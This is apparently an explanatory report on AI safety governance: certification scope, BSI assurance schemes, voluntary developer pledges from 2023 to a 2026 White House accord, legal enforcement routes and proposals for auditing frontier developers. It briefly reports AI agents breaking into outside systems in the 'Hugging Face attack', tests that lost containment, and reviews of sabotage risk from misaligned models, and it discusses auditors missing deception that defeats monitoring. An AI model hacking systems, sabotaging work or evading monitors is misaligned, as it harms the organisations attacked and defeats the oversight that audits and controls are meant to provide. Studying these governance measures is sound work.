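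Other companies define the scope of their certification by product. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, but its description does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Microsoft has one certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and announced another for Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry.

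The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate in January 2025 as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Anthropic now lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, which refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. This suggests, but does not prove, that the certificate covers only commercial products. The public register entry, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives no scope.

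Anthropic had been certified for about 15 months when the first of its misconfigured tests took place in April 2026. The incidents show that a certified developer can still lose control of a test. They don't prove that the audit was poor, because nothing public shows that the auditor had looked at those tests or at the contractor involved. Anthropic does not treat the certificate as a substitute for testing, since its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2025) lists certification, pre-deployment testing and outside evaluations as separate activities.

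### Guidance that assessors turn into checklists

Two other documents often mentioned alongside ISO/IEC 42001 offer guidance instead of requirements. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank with a chatbot would name the people responsible for it, work out whom it could harm, test how often it goes wrong, and decide which faults to fix first. ISO/IEC 23894 gives similar advice to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, according to AI Standards Hub's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.

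Neither document has a pass mark, so companies that sell assessments have to set their own. HITRUST, an American assurance company, derived 51 controls from the two documents. BSI's *AI Foundation Framework* (2026) includes a governance module that cites both documents and a standard on IT governance, but has only eight controls. A company takes three to four hours of training and assesses itself, and BSI then verifies the result.

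More controls don't always make an assessment stricter, since one demanding control can be stricter than ten vague ones. But a buyer can learn very little about how much work the assessor did from the names of the two documents on a certificate. BSI's logo is no more informative, because a company can earn the "BSI Mark of Trust" through either the eight-control module or a product assessment that BSI launched in October 2026.

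### BSI's three schemes and a bank's chatbot

BSI announced that assessment on 14 October together with two others, one for finished applications built on language models and one for high-risk biometric systems. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes all three.

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot that answers questions about accounts, fees and mortgages. The chatbot uses a frontier model through the developer's online service and looks up answers in the bank's own documents. The table also includes the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for comparison.

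| Assessment | What the company receives | What the bank could learn about the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| BSI's performance test of the chatbot | An independent evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement | How the model answers banking questions behind the bank's own prompts and filters |
| BSI's risk-management assessment of the chatbot | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust | Little directly; mainly whether the bank has prepared for the model's faults |
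| BSI's biometric assessment | Help preparing for a formal EU assessment, until BSI has the authority to carry one out | Nothing, because the chatbot is not a biometric system |
| The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Confirmation that the developer has put its management system into effect | Whether the developer has procedures and follows them, within the scope it chose |

The performance test covers the finished chatbot, including the bank's data, prompts, search system and filters. Testers can measure whether its answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. A test could catch the chatbot quoting last year's overdraft fee, for example. The fault might lie in an old document rather than the model, and the bank could check by replacing the document and asking again.

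If testers ask a model 300 questions and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. A bank that uses the model to answer 100,000 questions a month could still give almost 1,000 seriously wrong answers a month. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble what customers ask and the developer doesn't change the model afterwards.

The same test would reveal almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how it behaves with its safeguards removed. The bank's filters should block most requests unrelated to banking, which protects the bank's customers but also hides the model's other abilities from the tester.

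Testers do not need the developer's cooperation for this kind of work. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, is working with the software firm QuantPi on a method that gives statistical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour without access to its training data or internal parameters, according to lifePR's *TÜV SÜD and QuantPi are joining forces to ensure AI safety*. They designed it for robots and other machines, but it would also be practical for a bank, which has no access to the model's internals either.

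The risk-management assessment covers how well the bank identifies and controls the chatbot's risks. An assessor might ask who at the bank finds out when the developer updates the model, or what happens if the model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Anthropic's did in June. The bank could answer both questions well while knowing very little about how the developer trained the model. It could show the assessor the developer's system card, but an assessor of the bank's product would have no obvious way to verify it.

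According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, the scheme can also cover a model by itself. A frontier developer could therefore commission an assessment and give the assessor much closer access to the model than the bank can. The assessor would still judge the developer's risk management against general guidance, without the specific danger thresholds in a frontier safety framework.

The biometric scheme would matter if the bank added a feature that inferred customers' emotions from their faces or voices. The EU AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, along with remote biometric identification and some systems that sort people by their physical traits. This category doesn't include a face scan that only confirms a customer's identity at login.

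BSI assesses systems in the category under the Act's conformity assessment procedure, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Assessors review the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. If the feature ran on the frontier model, the bank would probably need documents that only the developer has.

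The scheme is a pilot for now. BSI obtained temporary Dutch accreditation for biometric assessments in March (BSI, 2026), but it must also be designated a "notified body" before its assessment can count as the formal assessment under the Act. The EU has postponed the relevant duties until 2 December 2027, which gives BSI some time to obtain the designation.

Germany's TÜV testing organisations plan to offer a joint certification programme for AI systems from 2027, which would also have three separate checks. The head of their association, Joachim Bühler, said buyers need to know which use the testers examined and which risks they covered, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The bank should check both points for any certificate its model supplier offers.

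### Suppliers and customers

ISO/IEC 42001 lists three controls for dealing with other organisations. A company should divide responsibilities clearly among itself, its partners, its suppliers and its customers. It should have a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it should take its customers' needs and expectations into account. The NIST framework adds that organisations should plan for failures in other companies' AI systems and keep monitoring any pre-trained models they build on.

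The control on dividing responsibilities fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests well. An auditor would probably look for a document that assigned someone to disconnect the machines, but the document would not prove that anyone had disconnected them.

The bank can itself monitor a supplier's model. It could ask its chatbot the same 200 questions every week and investigate when the answers change. The bank would not learn what the developer had altered, but it might notice the change before its customers did.

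Another control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for telling users of an AI system about incidents, but the organisations that suffered most from the incidents of 2026 were not users of the agents that attacked them. A developer could have a good plan for its users and still take months to tell an outsider such as Services Australia.

A certificate covers one company, even when that company's product contains another company's model. ServiceNow, which sells business software, publishes a scope statement limited to the management system for its own AI, including agents and tools that use "internally developed and third-party AI models". A customer can infer that the auditor looked at how ServiceNow manages those tools, but not at how the outside developers trained their models.

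In a survey of more than 500 companies by Germany's TÜV association and federal cybersecurity office, only 42% reported vetting suppliers or providers of AI, according to *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*. Among the companies that use AI, 52% test applications before using them.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Customer demand is one way a standard can become a practical condition of a sale without a law requiring it. Schellman reports that its clients seek certification because their customers request it. This demand also helps explain why certificates are often narrow in scope. Customers ask about the products they buy, and since nobody buys an unreleased research model, they have little reason to insist that a certificate cover one.

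The strength of this pressure is hard to judge. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation. In a TÜV survey, 73% of Germans considered voluntary certificates important. Both organisations sell assessments. A person who values a certificate may also still buy a cheaper product without one.

A contract can make a standard binding on a supplier. For example, a bank could require its model developer to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers training and testing, share the audit report, and give a month's notice of any change to the model. If the developer broke these terms, the bank could end the contract or claim damages. A large bank might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one would probably have to accept the developer's usual ones.

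Insurance could also give the bank a reason to pay for certification. In an invented example, an insurer charges the bank €200,000 a year to cover AI failures and offers a 10% discount for a certified product. The bank would save €20,000 a year, so it might find a €15,000 assessment worthwhile. Biometric Update reports that insurers increasingly want independent evidence about AI products, but gives no example of a policy that requires or rewards a certificate.

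The best-documented legal route is in the EU. On 23 July 2026, BSI published EN 18286, a European quality management standard for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). CSET attributes the same kind of benefit to the Code of Practice. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show compliance another way.

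Under the Act, this presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers quality management. DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows that the companion standard on risk management was still a draft in September. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace a conformity assessment where the Act requires one.

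EN 18286 also covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. It probably wouldn't apply to the bank's chatbot while the chatbot only explains fees, but probably would if the bank let the chatbot assess customers' creditworthiness. The developer of the underlying model would use the Code of Practice instead.

California's SB 53 applies directly to frontier developers but gives standards a weaker role. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law does not require it to meet any particular one. If a developer committed in its framework to run all its training and testing under ISO/IEC 42001, the state could enforce that commitment, even though the standard itself is voluntary.

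## Joint pledges, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

Frontier developers have also made safety promises together, usually at a government's invitation. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

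### The 2023 commitments to the White House

The first commitment was to have company staff and outside experts test models before release. Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, bias, a model's ability to copy itself, and the effects of connecting it to tools and other systems. As written, the commitment covered more than the current federal review under Executive Order 14409, which considers only hacking ability.

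The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models could and could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), think-tank researcher Tim Fist pointed out that this excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model each company had produced.

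Suppose a company's best model scored 60 on a general test when the industry's best scored 85, and the company then built one that scored 75. The September wording would cover the new model, but the July wording would not. Neither would clearly cover a later model that scored 74, even if the company connected it to customers' email and bank accounts.

The text also did little about open-weight models. Companies agreed to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this a "gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day.

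### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their actions. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. The commitment on reporting flaws, for example, became two indicators: whether the company offered a bounty or prize for finding weaknesses in its AI, and whether its existing bug bounty covered AI systems.

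Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

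| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
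| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed risk |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
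| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but its table of results gives Palantir full marks. Model weights had the worst result of the eight under either figure.

The high score for marking audio and images is misleading. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so a company that made no audio or image models received four points, equal to Apple's total score, without doing anything.

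The results on testing matter most for pre-deployment reviews. The researchers found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and of external red-teaming at eight. The other companies may have run such tests too, since they had promised to publish reports on their models but not proof that they were keeping the other seven commitments. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Still, at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three indicators on weight security, so others could probably have disclosed more.

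Some of the scores may be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. OpenAI might have tested whether its models could help with biological weapons even if it hadn't promised the White House that it would.

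Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on how the White House designed the commitments. The White House did not define what would count as keeping a promise to "protect children", for instance, or create any way to monitor compliance. It also asked nearly the same things of companies with very different roles. A firm that mainly uses other developers' models has few weights to protect, so a zero for weight security is weak evidence about its conduct. The researchers recommend writing separate commitments for each role in the AI supply chain and requiring companies to report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months.

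### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In November 2023, four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park AI summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The next summit, in Seoul that May, produced a more detailed pledge. Sixteen companies signed at first, including non-US companies such as Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the 2023 commitments in one paragraph and adds a duty to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025.

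Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk in its framework. It would assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment would cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people used it, and its foreseeable misuse. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The Seoul pledge covers more stages of a model's life than the 2023 text. It refers throughout to "models or systems", so it can include a developer's finished products. It contains little about suppliers, although the companies promised strong security for unreleased weights and protection against insider threats.

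It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has empowered a team. Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). More companies then signed, bringing the number of signatories to 20. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

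The increase from four frameworks to 12 suggests that the pledge had some effect. But independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice during much of the same period, so developers that sold models in Europe had another reason to write a framework.

Publishing a framework fulfilled only the first part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 frameworks committed each company to do. The researchers work for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

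The criteria are stricter than the Seoul pledge, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of it. Young companies would probably do badly against rules that took nuclear operators decades to develop. The researchers also assessed written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice. Their most useful comparison is between the companies. A typical company could triple its score, to 54%, by adopting the best existing answer to each criterion.

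The companies agreed in the Seoul text that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also avoided firm commitments to pause development, using phrases such as "may consider".

The Seoul pledge allowed a company to change its approach if it publicly explained why. Anthropic met this condition when it dropped its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026, because it published its reasons. Its new policy less clearly fits the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But since each company sets its own thresholds, an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

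### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Trump announced no means of enforcing it.

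The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four points at length. First, each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. Second, it will empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

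The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Channel NewsAsia (2026).

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
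| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. From 1 January, anyone can ask the six companies which auditors they have hired. But there may be little to review at the first board meetings. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine the company, and a committee could meet before the minimum standards were ready. None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit or publishing a report.

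Accounts differ on how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding deadlines but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House used even weaker language for the board meeting, with the words "will aim to".

The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline. The administration could use the report to say whether the companies had met their deadlines.

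### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord covers models "during training and deployment", so it appears to include models that a company never intends to sell. On that reading, OpenAI would have needed controls on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This broader coverage is the accord's main advance over the 2023 commitments.

The four points are much less clear about anything beyond the model, and none mentions the products that a developer builds. A company could monitor its models closely during training and pass its audit without giving the auditor any reason to open the chat application that most people use.

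The four points do not mention suppliers either. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the company and its evaluation partner misunderstood each other about the internet connection. The accord commits Anthropic to controls that keep its models from hacking, but it doesn't require Anthropic to check its contractors' work, and the evaluation partner has not signed the accord. A careful company would extend the controls to its contractors anyway. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other developers' models in their data centres, signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

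The companies promise to fix problems but not to tell the people harmed by them, and they make no specific promise to customers. Under the accord, the software firm that builds the hospital's scheduling agent would have no right to see the audit, learn about known weaknesses, or hear about an incident.

Several basic terms are also open to interpretation. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether internal controls are "robust", and whether a company that passes its audit is then safe from government action. Some protection would make a positive audit much more valuable to a company, and would also give the company a reason to look for a lenient auditor, since each company chooses its own.

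Cato nevertheless sees advantages in this looseness. Companies can adapt their controls as models change, and they don't have to wait for the government to license auditors. An auditor could also find a faulty process before it causes harm. These are good arguments for leaving the technical methods open, but weaker ones for not saying whether an audit should include contractors, since that question won't change with the next model.

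Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, so the companies may have to work out the missing terms among themselves. They agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices, but the smaller developers that might later have to follow those standards will not attend.

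### How a broken promise can have legal effects

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge can still get into legal trouble, mainly in two ways.

The first is the law on deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against business practices that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The agency has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually obtains an order to stop, and can then seek heavy penalties if the company disobeys it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

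Cato expects that the FTC could use the accord in this way, because the companies made their promises in public. The FTC's chances would depend on the wording. If a developer tells a bank in March 2027 that an external auditor checks its controls, but it hasn't hired one, that is a false statement of fact, and the bank may have chosen the developer because of it. A claim to have "robust" controls is harder to challenge, since courts often treat vague praise of one's own products as advertising that no sensible buyer relies on. A promise that the board "will aim to" do something by a certain date is harder still, because the company can miss the date and say that it tried.

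Enforcement also requires someone to bring a case. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball notes, left out the FTC. State attorneys general have powers similar to the FTC's under their own consumer laws, so enforcement doesn't depend only on the federal government. In California, a signatory that copied the accord's controls into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 could also be fined under that law for breaking them.

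Deception law gives companies an incentive not to sign safety pledges, because a developer that makes no promise can't be accused of breaking one. Negligence, the other legal route, can apply to companies that never signed a pledge.

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts often look at what others in the same business do. If an agent from a new developer broke into a hospital's records in 2028, the hospital could point out that the six leading companies all had external auditors and argue that a reasonable developer would have had one too. The new developer might reply that a small company can't be expected to afford what six rich ones can, or that an audit would not have stopped this particular agent.

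Cato suggests that the accord could in time become "de facto law" by this route. That is possible, but courts normally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as conclusive. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that a developer had met every point of the accord and had still been careless, for example by leaving a test connected to the internet.

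This route also depends on whether companies keep their promises. A plaintiff can't easily show that a practice is common if half the signatories ignore it or keep their records secret. The 2023 commitment on weight security would be a poor basis for such a claim, because Wang and colleagues found any public evidence at only five or six of the 16 companies. If the accord's signatories all hire auditors and say so, a plaintiff will have much better evidence.

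Courts know both areas of law well, but none appears to have applied either to a joint AI safety pledge. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack may not change that. The plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action allege that OpenAI broke a California law on unauthorised access to computers, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Courts have not ruled on the claims in that case or in California's own suit against OpenAI, and they could decide both without considering whether OpenAI kept a voluntary promise. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

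### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the companies agreed on their dates in Washington, several of them appeared at Buckingham Palace to support a more general pledge. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, in September. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published ten principles it had developed with companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

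Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the principles say AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it. They also call on developers to address "potential existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the foundation does not intend the principles to prescribe a regulatory system.

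Sources disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that they helped draft the principles but that none formally signed them. The difference has little practical effect because the document sets no deadlines and requires no reports.

One principle addresses a subject that the accord leaves out: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In the hospital example, the model's developer, the software firm and the hospital would share responsibility for the patients whose appointments the agent kept moving back. The principle doesn't settle how to divide that responsibility, or whether a developer could have foreseen a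 misread abbreviation.

The principles are so broad that a court would struggle to use them as a standard of care, and a regulator would struggle to show that a company had misled anyone by endorsing them. They are more likely to matter as a starting point for governments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and plans to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida this December.

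## Independent audits of a whole developer

The six companies that signed September's accord have promised to hire external auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028. The accord doesn't say how much an auditor should see or how thorough the work must be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, covers both in detail. Some of the co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

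### What an auditor would examine

Under the proposal, an auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judges the developer's systems and practices against laws, industry standards and the developer's own policies. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence, which California's SB 53 does not cover.

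Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of its developer. A developer has research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A single model can also suddenly become riskier if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Good security around a public service achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly secured research server.

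The auditor would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and the software around them. Hardware records can reveal work that the company has not mentioned. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a quarter, but its records account for only 8 × 10²⁶. The missing 2 × 10²⁶ may be idle time, but it is twice the training-compute threshold for a frontier model under SB 53, so the auditor should ask about it.

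The proposal leaves out firms that only build on other companies' models, such as the software firm with the hospital scheduling agent. The stated reasons are that a safer model benefits every product that uses it, and that an audit of one of these firms is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. The proposal deals mainly with closed models because open-weight models need different safeguards.

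### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a finding, whether good or bad. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
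| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Key systems with safeguards removed, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, all relevant staff, and anything else the auditor asks for | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
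| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites visited at short notice by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, but such audits might one day be used to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

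Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A developer counts as large under SB 53 only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost it less than 0.2% of that revenue. But a developer may release a new model before a four-month audit of the last one ends. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and withdraw or downgrade the finding when those conditions change. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, respond to releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

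### Checking that the weights are secure

An invented case shows what the higher levels add. A developer claims that its model weights are secure, and its head of security believes this. But an engineer once copied the weights to a research server to fix a bug and forgot to delete the copy, and 300 employees can access that server.

An AAL-1 auditor reads the security policy and gets a signed statement that the weights exist only in two protected data centres. The auditor interviews the head of security and a few colleagues, who describe sensible procedures. After six weeks, the auditor accurately reports finding no glaring gaps, but misses a copy of the weights outside those data centres because the audit relied on the company's account of where the weights are.

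An AAL-3 auditor can search the storage records of every server, talk to engineers on any team, and bring in specialists who try to steal the model's weights. Because the weight files are enormous, the search should find any forgotten copy of them, and continuous monitoring should catch new copies. This access would let the auditor report much more confidently where the weights are and which attacks the protections withstood.

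The auditor would still be assuming that the logs are complete and accurate. An employee with enough access could switch off the logging for an hour and leave with the weights on a portable drive. AAL-4 is meant to address this with records that nobody can alter unnoticed, surprise inspections, and rewards for employees who report a theft.

At any level, the auditor should first ask which attackers the developer is meant to be secure against. The EU Code's minimum is ten skilled criminals with €1 million, but weights that are safe from them may not be safe from a foreign intelligence service.

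### Auditors on the company's own staff

A developer can also check itself through an internal audit function. This function examines the company's controls and reports to the board, so that the managers it audits do not control the findings. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the function's possible scope into three layers.

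| Layer | What internal auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response, protection of weights | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, how staff pass on warnings | Slowly | Low |

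In this scheme, "system" means the technical and organisational arrangements around a model, not a finished product. Work on the model layer gives the most direct evidence of danger, but testing a model's refusals does not stop a thief from copying its weights. Governance is cheaper to audit and the findings stay valid for longer, but it is also the layer where a company can most easily satisfy an auditor with well-written documents. The Hugging Face attack involved all three layers: a model with dangerous tendencies, unmonitored tests, and warnings that did not reach the people in charge.

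Choosing between in-house and outside auditors means trading secrecy against independence. Employees can work with the company's most sensitive material without taking it to another firm, but the company pays their salaries and decides their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but hiring one gives more people access to the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each of them only the access they need. This is reasonable, though they analysed the options without testing them in a company. It also makes the audit depend heavily on the chief audit executive, who decides what the specialists see.

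The paper also cites an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so annual audits would skip generations of models. Very frequent audits would interrupt the people doing safety work.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, internal audit alone is not independent enough to reassure outsiders. Internal and external audits can still support each other. Internal auditors could have read the logs in May and June, when no outsider was present, and an external auditor could later check whether the board acted on their findings.

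### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's work with Anthropic is the most developed practical example of an outside review of a developer's risk report. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), along with one review by its own staff and another by METR. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment.

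Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR again saw the unredacted report and other internal material. It reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in places.

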